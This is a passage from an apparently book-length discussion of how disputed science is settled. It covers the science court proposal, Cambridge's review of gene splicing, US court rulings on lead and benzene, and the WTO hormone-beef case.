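Lenard and Stark had far better scientific credentials than Lysenko, but they had no practical results to promise, and Hitler never declared their physics to be the party's official position. The Nazis did much more damage to German physics through the racial laws of 1933, which drove out Jewish physicists whatever theories they held.

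## The science court proposal and the Cambridge review of gene splicing

In the Soviet genetics dispute, the same few people ruled on the facts and on farm policy. In the United States of the 1970s, people who wanted to separate those jobs tried two arrangements. A physicist proposed a "science court", in which scientists would hear both sides of a technical dispute and report the facts without advising anyone what to do. It never heard a major case. The city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, asked a board of residents whether universities could safely splice genes there. The board finished in about four months, and even the mayor who had opposed the research voted for the law that followed.

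### Case managers and scientist-judges

Arthur Kantrowitz, who ran an industrial research laboratory near Boston, published his science court proposal in the journal *Science* in 1967. He was worried about what he called mixed decisions, where an official must combine new, disputed science with a political or moral choice. Governments usually took such questions to an advisory committee. As Jurs (2010) recounts in *Science Court*, Kantrowitz objected that committee members often had preconceived ideas and did not have to answer to the public. He wanted different people to decide the facts and the policy, and no one to judge a case they were also arguing.

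In 1976 a task force of President Gerald Ford's administration worked out a procedure:

1. The organisers pick an issue on which the government will soon have to decide, and choose a case manager to argue for each side.
2. Each case manager submits a list of factual statements, leaving out any view about what the government should do.
3. The other side accepts or challenges each statement, and a neutral referee tries to settle disagreements that are only about wording.
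4. The case managers argue over the remaining statements at a public hearing, where they cross-examine each other in front of at least three scientist-judges.
5. The court publishes the statements nobody challenged, along with the judges' opinions on the rest.

The judges were to be established scientists from fields related to the disputed one. For a dispute about dioxin, the panel might include a statistician and a pathologist who had never worked on dioxin. They would know enough to follow the argument but have no published position to defend.

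Martin (1977) explains in *Proposed "Science Court"* that the court would make no decisions or recommendations. Allan Mazur, a sociologist on the task force, had earlier proposed much the same procedure. In his example, the judges could say how many cancers a given amount of radiation might cause, but they had no special wisdom about how many cancers people should accept in exchange for electricity. In terms of the action threshold, the judges would estimate the probability of harm, and elected officials would decide how bad each of the two errors would be.

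Kantrowitz disliked the name "science court", which came from the journalist Daniel Greenberg. Mazur (1993), in *The Science Court*, thought the name caused trouble almost from the start, because critics wrote about a "supreme court" of science. The plan still won support. About 250 people came to discuss it at Leesburg, Virginia, in September 1976, and the anthropologist Margaret Mead, its best-known critic, eventually endorsed a trial run. By January 1977 the leaders of the major US scientific societies had endorsed one too. Jimmy Carter became president that month, but his staff had other priorities and the plans faded.

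### A rehearsal by letter

Mazur had meanwhile tested the referee's role in a real dispute. Utilities in upstate New York wanted to build 765-kilovolt power lines, and two scientists at a veterans' hospital in Syracuse, Robert Becker and Andrew Marino, argued that the lines' electromagnetic fields might harm people living nearby. Mazur wrote to them and to four experts who thought the fields were safe. The two sides had argued in the same hearings for about three years but had almost no direct contact.

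In their first list, Becker and Marino claimed that fields of this kind can cause biological effects in people, that the fields from power lines probably will, and that nobody can show such effects are harmless. Most of the other experts complained that these claims were vague and untestable. *Separating Disputes over Facts from Disputes over Values* (Mazur, Marino and Becker, 1981) illustrates the problem with an invented dispute over apple juice. If someone claims that drinking five gallons a year has harmful effects, judges can reject the claim only if they have evidence against every possible kind of illness. They will never have that evidence, so their report will leave some unwarranted doubt about apple juice.

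The revised list was much better because a study could now contradict it. It said that people exposed to the fields for as little as five years would be more likely to differ from unexposed people in growth, stress, heart and nervous function, and behaviour, and it named measures such as blood pressure and reaction time. One expert still thought it almost impossible to judge, because Becker and Marino could name other measures if those showed no difference. He suggested fixing a complete list beforehand. Two others found the claims specific enough to disagree with. Mazur's letters also cleared up a misunderstanding. Becker and Marino had thought one opponent believed weak fields could have no biological effects at all, which he denied.

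The experts who thought the lines were safe then refused to take part in a hearing. One said that the adversary approach was "anti-science". Another feared that a hearing would give Marino's arguments undeserved credibility, and a third that an untried court might contradict the National Academy of Sciences. These worries are reasonable for a side whose view already prevails. Mazur later found that in every trial of the procedure he knew of, the side losing the policy fight likewise wanted to take part, while the winning side had to be pushed.

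### Facts, values and false finality

Critics of the science court called it "profoundly naïve" and said that facts and values can't be separated cleanly enough for it to work. A US government report under Vice President Al Gore dismissed the idea for this reason in 1993. Kantrowitz (1995), in *The Separation of Facts and Values*, replied that "you can better separate facts and values if you try". He argued that people who both state the facts and make the policy will be tempted to bend the facts to make the policy look attractive, especially when their audience has no first-hand knowledge.

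In a more modest reply, Mazur granted that values run through all human discourse, but said the court had to remove them only in blatant cases, where people who want different policies report different facts. Values that both sides share, or that are too subtle to affect a decision, could stay.

The rat liver slides in the dioxin dispute are a hard case for both replies, because the three readings gave very different tumour counts even though the pathologists were all answering a factual question. In a science court, both sides would probably have accepted all three sets of counts as accurate records of what the pathologists reported, and the judges could have explained why the readings differed. But the judges could not have given a regulator one number without choosing how to classify borderline slides.

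The judges would also have needed a standard of evidence. Mazur and colleagues use the example of a claim that radiation causes "significantly more" colon cancer. By the usual statistical convention, a result is significant if chance alone would produce one at least as large less than 5% of the time. If the figure were 6%, judges who followed the convention would have to find against the claim, though the study would still suggest that radiation was causing cancers. Choosing the cutoff is partly a value judgement, as Douglas argued, and the court was supposed to leave value judgements to politicians. Kantrowitz did not address this problem in his 1995 reply.

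In Mazur's examples, evasion is a more common problem than the exaggeration some critics expected from case managers. One opponent of supersonic aircraft suggested asking whether their exhaust would reduce ozone by "up to 20 percent", which would be true even if the reduction were tiny. Kantrowitz's remedy was a rule that scientists who address the public on policy must be ready to answer questions from expert opponents. Hearings he ran at Berkeley and Dartmouth give this some support. They covered chemical leaks at Love Canal, a neighbourhood in New York State, and the "Star Wars" missile defence system. Mazur reports that opponents who met in such hearings disagreed about fewer facts than they had expected. However, the hearings were more like college seminars than court trials, and nobody stood to lose a permit or a contract.

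Critics also feared that a verdict from scientist-judges would seem final, and some compared the plan to Orwell's *1984*. Kantrowitz answered that a government which has to act early should treat the facts as an interim statement and keep the question open. He thought the most important facts were admissions of what science does not yet know. This was good advice, but the court could not enforce it, and newspapers would find it easier to report that the court had found power lines safe than to explain that the finding was interim.

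By 1993 Mazur had decided that the science court didn't need judges. In his experience, existing data could never settle the claims that opponents still disputed at the end, so judges would only report that the answer was unknown. He preferred a mediator who would help the two sides write down where they agreed and disagreed. This would remove most of the worry about false finality, but it would work badly when one side is wrong. Petr Konstantinov had good field data against Lysenko's seed treatment in the 1930s, and a list of agreed and disputed claims would have given his trials the same standing as Lysenko's questionnaires.

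### The power line across western Minnesota

The best chance to try a science court on a live dispute came in Minnesota. Two electricity cooperatives wanted to run a 400-kilovolt line from North Dakota through eight Minnesota counties, much of it across farmland. The state's Environmental Quality Council held hearings, rejected claims that the line would harm people's health, and granted a construction permit in June 1976. In 1977 the governor, Rudy Perpich, brought in a mediator, and the cooperatives agreed to postpone work along the route during the talks. The talks reached an impasse in March, and on 30 September the Minnesota Supreme Court ruled unanimously for the cooperatives.

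Perpich's attempt to set up a science court came after that ruling. Helland (1978), in *Chronology of Power Line Controversy*, a memorandum for state legislators, lists what happened:

| Date | Response to the science court |
|---|---|
| 19 November 1977 | Groups opposing the line agree to it without insisting on a halt to construction |
| 30 November | The cooperatives reject it and suggest a scientific advisory committee instead |
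| 15 December | Opponents meeting in the town of Lowry demand a science court by 1 January |
| 19 December | Perpich announces that the cooperatives have agreed to take part |
| 20 December | Opponents meeting in Lowry refuse unless construction stops |
| 17 January 1978 | Perpich's office holds a meeting to start choosing case managers, and the opponents do not come |

The protests had become violent by then. According to MinnPost's *In the 1970s, some Minnesota farmers were very upset about a plan* (2020), opponents blocked surveyors and damaged equipment, and gunshots injured a guard. On the day of the January meeting, troopers were hurt in a clash near Villard and police arrested 14 people. A week later, Perpich told the legislature that he still thought a science court was the best way to resolve the dispute. The cooperatives promised to correct any hazard discovered, even if they had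 to dismantle the line, and offered to fly opponents to the Pacific coast and Canada to meet people who lived near similar lines.

The cooperatives' refusal in November fits Mazur's pattern, since they had just won in the state's highest court, but the opponents' refusal in December does not fit, because they were losing. The opponents most likely refused because construction would have continued during the hearing, and a finding in the farmers' favour might have come after the towers were up. They may also have doubted that the cooperatives would ever take down a finished line.

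Besides the possible health risks, farmers objected to the utilities' power to force them to sell rights-of-way, and a finding that the line's fields were harmless would still have left them with towers in their crops. A science court also could not simply have reused the list from Syracuse, which dealt with alternating current, because the Minnesota line carried direct current, whose fields do not alternate.

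Banks (1980), in *Science Court Proposal in Retrospect*, concluded from the Minnesota case that a science court could help with narrow regulatory questions while the disagreement was still among scientists, but not once it had reached the public. The physicist Mike Casper and Paul Wellstone, who wrote one of the main accounts of the failure, were close to the dispute. Casper and the farmer Alice Tripp ran against Perpich in the 1978 Democratic primary, and Tripp says in *Farmers Topple Towers* (Tripp, 1980) that they won 20% of the vote.

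Later proposals have mostly been about lawsuits. Jurs wants Congress to create a federal Court of Scientific Jurisdiction for the most complex technical cases. Its rulings would bind the parties, unlike those of Kantrowitz's court, which was designed to have no legal power. In *Redesigning the Science Court*, Sevier describes the idea of moving such cases out of the ordinary courts as controversial.

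### Cambridge and the Harvard laboratory

In the early 1970s biologists learned to make recombinant DNA by cutting DNA from one organism and joining it to the DNA of another, often inside the gut bacterium *E. coli*. Some worried that a bacterium carrying a gene from a tumour virus, for example, might escape and infect people. At a conference at Asilomar, California, in February 1975, scientists agreed that most of the work could go ahead if laboratories matched their precautions to the estimated risk. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, turned this approach into guidelines.

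The guidelines had two containment scales. Physical containment ran from P1, an ordinary laboratory, to P4, a sealed one for the most dangerous work. Biological containment, with levels labelled EK, meant using weakened bacteria that would struggle to survive outside the laboratory. Harvard planned a P3 facility.

The Asilomar conference also made the public aware of gene-splicing research, and the National Library of Medicine notes that Berkeley and San Diego, like Cambridge, tried to regulate it. In Cambridge, a local newspaper wrote about Harvard's plans, and the city council, under Mayor Alfred Vellucci, held its first hearing on 23 June 1976, the day the NIH released its guidelines. Science for the People's *Current Opinion* reported that after a second crowded hearing on 7 July, the council voted 5–4 for a three-month "good faith" moratorium on P3 and P4 experiments. The council also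 voted to set up a review board.

The city manager, James Sullivan, had to choose the members. In his letter to the council (City of Cambridge, 1976), he rejected a mixture of supporters, opponents and neutral citizens because the partisans would spend their time trying to win over the neutrals. He also rejected a panel of biologists because the dispute had started among scientists and, he wrote, it would be very hard to find knowledgeable ones without preconceived views. Sullivan therefore chose residents, whereas Kantrowitz had wanted to avoid this problem by using scientists from a neighboring field.

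He picked people from different parts of the city, including a nun who worked at a Catholic hospital, a structural engineer, a former mayor who was in business, a former city councillor, and a public health nurse. Two members were doctors, one of them a specialist in infectious diseases. According to Cambridge Day, none of the members had done biology research.

Sullivan asked the review board whether P3 research in the city "may have any adverse effect on public health". He gave its members the NIH guidelines and material from both sides. They could hire consultants with his approval, and request laboratory plans and reports from the universities' safety committees. They met twice a week for four months and heard both sides much as a jury would. The Harvard Crimson's *Testing 'God's Law'* reports 75 hours of testimony from at least 35 people, followed by 25 hours of deliberation. The board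 found unanimously that the research could safely go ahead under rules slightly stricter than the NIH's.

Scientists on both sides praised the board. George Wald, a Harvard biologist who opposed the research, told The Harvard Crimson that it had "exercised sober judgement", and Matthew Meselson, who supported the research, was also impressed. Wald's praise is the better evidence that the process was fair, because the decision had gone against him.

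### What the city enacted and what happened next

The council turned almost all of the recommendations into law on 7 February 1977, by nine votes to none. Under City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977), laboratories had to follow the NIH guidelines and several local rules:

- All P3 experiments had to use bacteria weakened to at least the EK2 level, and the city banned anything the NIH considered more hazardous than P3 with EK2.
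- Laboratories had to train their staff, test the new organisms for resistance to common antibiotics, and try to check whether the bacteria were surviving in workers' guts.
- Each institution's safety committee had to include a technician and a community representative with no ties to the institution.
- A new Cambridge Biohazards Committee would review proposals and inspect laboratories. Violations carried a fine of $200 a day, and the health commissioner could close the facility.

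Kantrowitz complained that fears pile up because they lead to restrictions that prevent anyone from testing whether the fears were justified. Cambridge largely avoided this problem by letting most of the research go ahead and requiring laboratories to look for signs of trouble. Its rules also changed whenever the NIH guidelines did, although the city committee had to approve experiments that the NIH moved to a lower level of containment.

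The feared epidemic has not happened. Nobody has traced an outbreak of disease to the escape of a bacterium made by gene splicing, though laboratory workers have occasionally infected themselves with engineered strains of viruses that infect people anyway. The NIH began relaxing its guidelines in 1978 and had lowered or dropped the requirements for most experiments by the early 1980s. The safety record of the first two years is weak evidence that the original fears were exaggerated, because the precautions might have prevented an accident. The decades of work under looser rules are much better evidence. The moratorium was not necessarily a mistake, though, because nobody had that evidence in 1976 and a delay of a few months did little harm.

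In 1980 the city council reactivated its board to study a new question, commercial manufacturing with recombinant DNA (McKibben, *City Committee Will Study Manufacture Using DNA*, 1980). The oversight committee continues as the Cambridge Biosafety Committee under the City of Cambridge's *Recombinant DNA Ordinance* (2022).

### Why one worked and the other did not

The science court came closer than the Cambridge review to declaring a standard of evidence. Its referee pushed each side to say what result would prove it wrong, though the plan left open how strong that result had to be. Sullivan's letter set no such standard, and no evidence could have ruled out "any adverse effect" on public health. In practice, the board answered an easier question, whether the research was safe enough under particular precautions. Its answer combined a finding about the risk with a judgement about how much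 risk the city should accept. Anyone who disagreed could at least see in the ordinance where the board had drawn the line.

The circumstances probably mattered more than either design. Cambridge stopped the P3 work before its board met, and the council was waiting for an answer. In Minnesota the state had already approved the line, the courts had upheld it, and crews were building. Cambridge could also compromise by adding precautions, whereas a safer tower would not have satisfied a farmer who did not want one in his field. A pause alone would not have been enough, since the Minnesota mediation failed even though the cooperatives had agreed to hold off. A science court might well have worked in Cambridge, and a board of residents probably could not have settled the power line dispute by January 1978.

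## The benzene case and the burden of proof in US courts

A judge can rule on a safety regulation without deciding whether a chemical is dangerous, by asking which side had the burden of proof and whether it produced enough evidence. Kantrowitz's scientist-judges would not have had this option. US courts used it in 1976 over lead in petrol and in 1980 over benzene in factories. In both disputes, everyone agreed that the substance was poisonous at high doses, but the evidence about low doses was patchy. The courts upheld the lead rule and struck down the benzene rule.

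### Lead in petrol

Refiners had added lead to petrol since the 1920s to stop engines knocking. The Clean Air Act let the EPA regulate a fuel additive if its emissions "will endanger" public health. In 1973 the agency found that lead from exhausts presented "a significant risk of harm" and ordered refiners to phase the lead down. The Ethyl Corporation, which made the additive, and several other companies sued. People also take in lead from food, water and old paint, so it was hard to show that the share from cars had made anyone ill. The companies argued that the law required such proof.

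A three-judge panel of the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, at first struck the rule down as arbitrary, as Environmental Law Reporter's *Ethyl Corp. v. EPA* (1975) records. The full court reheard the case and upheld the rule five to four in the D.C. Circuit's *Ethyl Corporation v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1976). Judge Skelly Wright wrote for the majority that people can be in danger before they are harmed. He treated danger as a combination of probability and severity, so a small chance of grave harm could count as much as a large chance of slight harm. This is close to the reasoning behind the action threshold. The EPA could therefore act on many suggestive studies, even though none settled the matter alone.

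Environmental Law Reporter's *Precautionary Controls* (1976) noted how deeply the majority and minority differed. Even two judges who voted for the rule disagreed about the role of judges. David Bazelon thought that judges without technical training should check an agency's procedures and not evaluate the studies, while Harold Leventhal thought they had to learn enough science to check the agency's reasoning.

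Later evidence favoured the EPA. Between 1976 and 1980 the average level of lead in Americans' blood fell by more than a third as refiners used less lead. In 1977 Congress rewrote the test to cover pollution that "may reasonably be anticipated to endanger" health, and the Supreme Court later applied that wording to greenhouse gases in *Massachusetts v. EPA*.

### From 10 parts per million to 1

Benzene is a liquid that evaporates quickly, and manufacturers use it to make solvents, detergents, pesticides and motor fuel. From 1971 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) limited the benzene in workplace air to 10 parts per million (ppm), averaged over eight hours. In February 1978 it cut the limit to 1 ppm because benzene causes leukaemia, a cancer of the white blood cells.

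Most of the evidence for that link came from heavy exposure. Government researchers had found at least five times the expected number of leukaemia cases among people who worked in the 1940s at two Ohio plants making Pliofilm, a plastic film. Their interim report wrongly suggested that these workers had breathed no more than 15 ppm. In 1977, OSHA relied on the report to set an emergency limit, which a court blocked. OSHA then conceded that the report did not show leukaemia at exposures below 25 ppm.

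Stevens (1980), writing the Supreme Court's leading opinion in *Industrial Union Dept., AFL-CIO v. American Petroleum Institute*, found the evidence of harm at or below the old exposure limit "sketchy at best". A Dow Chemical study had found three leukaemia deaths among 594 workers, where 0.2 would be expected, and those three had apparently never breathed more than 9 ppm. But all three had probably worked with other suspect chemicals, and Dow had found no leukaemia deaths among workers with much heavier exposure. Some studies also reported damaged chromosomes or slight blood changes at low levels, though nobody could say how often these led to disease.

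OSHA did not think it needed more evidence. Its policy was to presume that a carcinogen has no safe level unless someone proves otherwise, and to set the lowest limit that industry could feasibly meet. When it proposed the new limit, it asked for comments on whether 1 ppm was feasible, but not on whether exposure at 10 ppm was harmful.

An industry witness estimated that, at current exposures, benzene would cause at most two deaths every six years among about 30,000 workers. OSHA rejected this figure, citing seven excess leukaemia deaths over 25 years among some 600 workers at the Ohio plants, although it admitted that exposures there had been higher. It said that nobody could calculate the risk at low doses, and it called the likely benefits of the new limit "appreciable" without giving a number.

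The witness's estimate of two deaths every six years among 30,000 workers is a yearly risk of 1 in 90,000 per worker, or about 1 in 2,000 over a 45-year career. Many of those workers were exposed to far less than the legal limit of 10 ppm, so the risk at the limit would have been higher. OSHA could have adopted the estimate as a minimum and said that this risk was too high.

OSHA estimated that compliance would cost $266 million in equipment, up to $205 million in first-year operating costs, and $34 million a year after that. It would lower exposure for about 35,000 workers. The initial cost per worker ranged from $1,390 in rubber manufacturing to about $82,000 in the refineries that produced benzene.

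### What counts as a significant risk

The Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 defines a safety standard as one "reasonably necessary or appropriate" for safe employment. A separate clause on toxic materials requires the Secretary of Labor to ensure "to the extent feasible" that no employee suffers material harm, even after a working lifetime of exposure. OSHA based its benzene limit on the toxic-materials clause, but an appeals court relied on the definition and struck it down because OSHA had not shown that the limit's benefits bore a reasonable relationship to its costs.

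On 2 July 1980 the Supreme Court agreed with that result by five votes to four, but no single opinion commanded a majority.

| Justices | Vote | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Stevens, Burger, Stewart | Strike down | OSHA had to show a significant risk at 10 ppm and had not tried |
| Powell | Strike down | OSHA had tried and fallen short, and it also had to weigh costs against benefits |
| Rehnquist | Strike down | Congress had unconstitutionally left the basic choice to the Secretary |
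| Marshall, Brennan, White, Blackmun | Uphold | OSHA had substantial evidence of a risk and did not have to measure it |

Stevens reasoned that "safe" does not mean free of risk. People drive cars and breathe city air without calling either unsafe, so a workplace is unsafe only if it poses a significant risk to workers. OSHA therefore had to show that long-term exposure to 10 ppm of benzene "more likely than not" presented such a risk.

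He gave two examples. A one-in-a-billion chance of dying of cancer from a drink of chlorinated water is clearly not significant, but a reasonable person might well consider it significant if regularly inhaling petrol vapour containing 2% benzene carries a one-in-a-thousand chance of death. The gap between the examples is narrower than it looks, because the first is a risk per drink and the second comes from regular exposure. Someone who has four drinks of water a day for 70 years has about 100,000 drinks, for a lifetime risk of about 1 in 10,000.

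The burden was also lighter than "more likely than not" suggests. OSHA had to show only that a risk of perhaps one in a thousand was probably real, not that benzene would probably kill any particular worker. It could choose cautious assumptions if reputable scientists supported them, and it could decide for itself, at least at first, which risks were significant. In the threshold formula, a 50% cutoff gives the two errors equal weight, but an agency that can make cautious assumptions can give more weight to missed hazards.

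Only three justices signed the part of the opinion that set out the burden of proof and the two examples. Powell joined the rest but not that part. He thought OSHA could rely on the weight of expert opinion if nobody could calculate the risk. *The Significant Risk Test and OSHA's Attempts to Regulate Toxic Substances*, a law-review comment on the case, called the decision "lengthy and confusing".

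Stevens also wrote that the justices had no opinion on what findings the evidence might support. They sent the rule back without deciding whether 10 ppm of benzene causes leukaemia.

### The argument over who bears the uncertainty

Stevens's best argument was that OSHA's policy had no stopping point. Thousands of workplace substances were known or suspected carcinogens. If any evidence of cancer at high doses justified the lowest feasible limit, OSHA could impose enormous costs on almost any industry, however small the risk. Industry could in principle defeat a rule by proving that a safe level existed, but no study can rule out a very small risk. The policy therefore nearly failed the third question in the test for an override, which is whether contrary evidence could reopen the matter.

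OSHA did not fully apply its own reasoning. It exempted some 795,000 petrol station workers and required no medical examinations where benzene stayed below 0.5 ppm. These compromises were sensible, but they meant that OSHA was already treating some risks as too small to act on without saying where the cutoff was.

Powell added that a poorly targeted rule can lead to deaths. The rule required spending $82,000 per refinery worker, enough to cover the initial costs for 59 rubber workers. An agency that doesn't estimate benefits cannot tell which hazard to address first, and may leave workers less safe overall for the same money.

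Marshall argued in dissent that direct evidence of the risk between 1 and 10 ppm would be unavailable for years, and that workers would go on breathing benzene in the meantime. Leukaemia can appear 20 years or more after exposure, and lower doses seemed to lengthen the delay. Employers had kept few records of exposure, and the 10 ppm limit was recent. He complained that the ruling put the burden of medical uncertainty "squarely on the shoulders of the American worker".

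He also thought a demand for numbers could make regulation less honest, much the same worry that Douglas raised about the dioxin figures. Any estimate for low doses would rest on assumptions that science could not confirm, so OSHA would have to present a policy choice as a measurement. He denied that OSHA had applied its cancer policy blindly, since it had heard 95 witnesses over 17 days and compiled more than 50 volumes of evidence.

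Marshall seems to have had the better case on the wording of the law. Congress had debated the clause on toxic materials at length without mentioning the definition Stevens relied on. Rehnquist, who voted against the rule, also doubted that the definition limited the more specific clause. Stevens was closer to right on the practical question, because OSHA could produce a defensible estimate once it had to. Marshall saw that the agency might then be able to issue the same limit again.

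### The 1987 limit and the cost of waiting

OSHA did that, but it took seven years. Part of the new evidence came from the same Ohio plants. *Benzene and leukemia* (Rinsky et al., 1987) estimated each worker's total exposure from old air samples, filling the gaps by interpolation, so the researchers could now compare deaths at different levels of exposure. The workers had died of leukaemia at 3.4 times the expected rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 6.4).

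By 1986, when unions sued to make OSHA act faster, the D.C. Circuit described benzene's significant health risks as undisputed. OSHA's final rule, *Benzene* (1987), restored the limit of 1 ppm and capped short-term exposure at 5 ppm. According to The Synergist's *More Lessons from Early Warnings* (2016), OSHA now predicted 10 deaths per 1,000 workers even at the new limit. If risk is proportional to exposure, the old limit would have led to about 100 deaths per 1,000, a hundred times the risk in Stevens's petrol example.

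Nicholson and Landrigan (1989), in *Quantitative assessment of lives lost due to delay in the regulation*, tried to count the deaths caused by the delay in regulating benzene. They estimated that 9,600 workers had been exposed to between 1 and 10 ppm and another 370 to more than 10 ppm. They took the relationship between dose and leukaemia from three studies and assumed that lower or shorter exposure causes proportionately fewer deaths. On this basis, they estimated that exposures above 1 ppm between 1978 and 1987 would eventually cause between 30 and 490 extra deaths from leukaemia, not counting other blood diseases.

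The upper estimate of 490 deaths looks high. By OSHA's 1987 figure, nine years at a full 10 ppm would kill about 20 workers in every 1,000, or 200 of these 9,970. A toll of 490 would require a risk well above OSHA's estimate, exposures far above 10 ppm among the most exposed workers, or many more people passing through the jobs. The Supreme Court is not responsible for the whole delay, since its ruling left OSHA free to issue a new rule as soon as it could support one, and OSHA did not finish until 1987. Still, even the low estimate is 30 deaths, and the old limit turned out to be much more dangerous than the industry witness had claimed.

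In 1980 the US Supreme Court left open whether OSHA must also weigh costs against benefits. In 1981 it ruled in a case about cotton dust that OSHA does not have to. Once OSHA has found a significant risk, it can require whatever protection is feasible.

Marshall's fear that uncertain risks would go unregulated came true in at least one industry. According to a U.S. Department of Justice brief, medical experts agreed that dust in cottonseed oil mills had some biological activity like that of dust in textile mills, where it causes lung disease. They unanimously recommended medical checks for the workers. But the Secretary of Labor found too little evidence that the dust posed a significant risk and that lower exposure limits would substantially reduce it. Marshall also wrongly predicted that the Court's approach would eventually be abandoned. OSHA's *Benzene* notice of 2025 still applies the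 significant-risk test and relies on the finding made in 1987.

### Do judges apply the standards evenly?

A standard of evidence can settle disputes fairly only if judges hold both sides to it. Republican presidents had appointed all five justices who struck down the benzene limit, but also two of the four dissenters, so party alone does not explain the vote.

In *The Real World of Arbitrariness Review*, Miles and Sunstein (2008) studied how appeals court judges voted in many cases where someone challenged a decision by the EPA or the National Labor Relations Board as arbitrary. Since a 1983 Supreme Court ruling on car safety, courts have taken a "hard look" at such challenges, checking whether the agency considered the evidence and gave good reasons. Miles and Sunstein compared votes on liberal agency decisions, which tend to be the ones businesses challenge, with votes on conservative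 ones.

Republican appointees were significantly more likely to strike down liberal decisions than conservative ones, and Democratic appointees did the opposite. Strictness toward agencies alone would not explain this pattern, because stricter judges would strike down more decisions of both kinds. Sunstein and Miles (2009), in *Depoliticizing Administrative Law*, report the same division when judges interpret statutes. Voting was most political when presidents of one party had appointed all three judges on a panel. Judges voted less politically on mixed panels, possibly because a colleague from the other side can point out a weak argument or threaten to dissent.

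Vote counts cannot show which judges were right or whether they misread the evidence, though experiments are better suited to testing for misreading. Miles and Sunstein did not conclude that politics dominates judges' votes, but they seriously doubted that hard-look review works as a neutral check on agencies' errors and biases, and suggested that courts might soften it. Strauss replied that the tension between judges and agencies is much older than the doctrines Miles and Sunstein blamed, and that those doctrines handle it more reasonably than the two scholars allowed.

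Under *Chevron v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1984), judges had to accept an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute if it was reasonable. The Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* in June 2024 in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*. Judges must now decide for themselves what a statute means, though an agency's expertise may persuade them. The majority argued that interpreting the law is the courts' job. Another argument for the change is practical, since under *Chevron* a statute's meaning could change whenever a new administration reinterpreted it.

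The ruling would have made little difference to the benzene case. Stevens interpreted the Act himself, four years before *Chevron*, though Marshall objected that the Court owed OSHA's reading some deference. Agencies keep much of their authority over the facts. OSHA would still estimate how many workers benzene kills at 10 ppm, and a court would have to accept the finding if substantial evidence supported it. Where Congress has given an agency discretion, for example by telling it to set "appropriate" limits, judges check that the agency has stayed within its powers and reasoned properly. Earlier rulings that relied on *Chevron* remain in force.

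The end of *Chevron* deference gives judges more say over what the law means but leaves hard look review in place, which is not what Miles and Sunstein recommended. The outcome of a challenge may now depend more on which judges hear it. But Miles and Sunstein also found partisan voting among judges while *Chevron* still applied, so requiring judges to defer had not kept politics out of their decisions.

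## Hormone-treated beef and modified crops at the World Trade Organization

Governments can challenge each other's regulations at the World Trade Organization (WTO), which has judged disputes under trade agreements since 1995. The United States and Canada challenged the European Union there twice, over beef from cattle treated with growth hormones and over genetically modified crops. Both times they accused the EU of restricting food without evidence of danger, and they largely won. The EU still bans the beef, and it has only recently relaxed its rules for some modified plants.

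### When a country may restrict food on health grounds

Governments need to keep dangerous food out, but a health rule is also a convenient way to protect farmers from foreign competition. The agreement on sanitary measures, part of the WTO's *Agreement Establishing the World Trade Organization*, tries to tell the two apart by asking for evidence. Three of its provisions matter most here:

- Under Article 2.2, a country may not keep a restriction "without sufficient scientific evidence", unless Article 5.7 applies.
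- Under Article 5.1, it must base the restriction on a risk assessment. For additives and contaminants in food, this means evaluating "the potential for adverse effects" on health.
- Under Article 5.7, if the evidence is insufficient, it may restrict a product provisionally on the information available. It must then look for the missing evidence and review the restriction within a reasonable time.

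Each country can still choose how much risk to accept, even if its limit is stricter than the international standard, but other governments can demand evidence that the hazard might be real. Article 5.7 gives countries a legal right to take precautions and requires those that do to carry out research.

A panel, usually of three people, hears each complaint. The losing side could appeal to the Appellate Body until December 2019, when that body stopped taking cases because the United States had blocked the appointment of new members.

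### The hormone ban and the studies behind it

Ranchers in North America give cattle hormones to make them grow faster on less feed. The dispute concerned three natural hormones (oestradiol, progesterone and testosterone) and three synthetic ones (trenbolone acetate, zeranol and melengestrol acetate, or MGA). According to the WTO Appellate Body's *EC Measures Concerning Meat and Meat Products (Hormones)* (1998), European ministers restricted hormones in 1981 but let member states keep allowing five of the six until their effects had been studied in detail. By 1988 ministers had banned all six for growth promotion, in both European and imported meat.

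Several of the studies that the EU submitted in its defence examined residues in meat. They included a 1982 report by its own scientific committees, and reports from 1988 and 1989 by JECFA, an expert committee that advises the United Nations' food standards body. Contrary to the EU's position, they concluded that the hormones they assessed were safe if farmers followed good veterinary practice.

The EU therefore relied mainly on monographs by the International Agency for Research on Cancer and on articles by individual scientists, which showed that such hormones can cause cancer. The Appellate Body accepted that there was a general risk, but found that none of this work dealt with the residues left in meat from treated cattle. People's bodies already make oestradiol, so evidence that it can cause cancer does not establish whether the amount in a steak adds much to the risk.

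George Lucier, one of the scientists who advised the panel, said that about 110,000 of every million women would get breast cancer, and estimated that one of those cases would come from eating meat from cattle treated as prescribed. The Appellate Body calculated that up to 371 people in the EU could get cancer this way, but it had applied a rate for women to the whole population of 371 million. Counting only women gives about 190 cases over their lifetimes, or two or three a year. A government could reasonably decide that this is too many when the benefit is cheaper beef. But Lucier had not studied the residues himself, and the Appellate Body did not think his estimate outweighed the work of people who had.

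### Minority opinions, misuse and missing data

Although the EU lost, the ruling left governments considerable room for precaution. The WTO Appellate Body ruled that a risk assessment need not reflect what most scientists think. A responsible government may act in good faith on "a divergent opinion coming from qualified and respected sources", especially when lives are at stake. It also does not have to show that the risk reaches a minimum size. The US Supreme Court had required regulators to show a significant risk in the benzene case, whereas the EU could in principle have banned hormones over a one-in-a-million risk if residue studies had supported that figure.

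The EU's most promising argument was that farmers might misuse the hormones. The reassuring studies assumed good veterinary practice, but too high a dose may leave much more hormone in the meat. The panel had dismissed this as "risk management", a policy question that did not belong in a scientific assessment. The Appellate Body disagreed, noting that the agreement never mentions risk management, and wanted assessors to consider "the real world where people live and work and die". But the EU had produced only one systematic paper on the problem, which set out a way to analyse it without investigating how often misuse happened.

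The EU also argued that the precautionary principle had become part of international law. The Appellate Body declined to settle that question but held that, either way, the principle could not replace a risk assessment. Article 5.7 was the obvious alternative, but the EU had told the panel that it was not relying on that article, presumably because it wanted a permanent ban.

This decision looks especially damaging to the EU in the case of MGA. The United States and Canada said they had assessed the risks of MGA and approved it, but they withheld their studies as confidential. The EU had no study of MGA and lost on this hormone because it had no risk assessment. It seems unfair that an exporter can keep its safety data secret and then win because the importer has none. Under Article 5.7, the same lack of data would have been an argument for a provisional ban.

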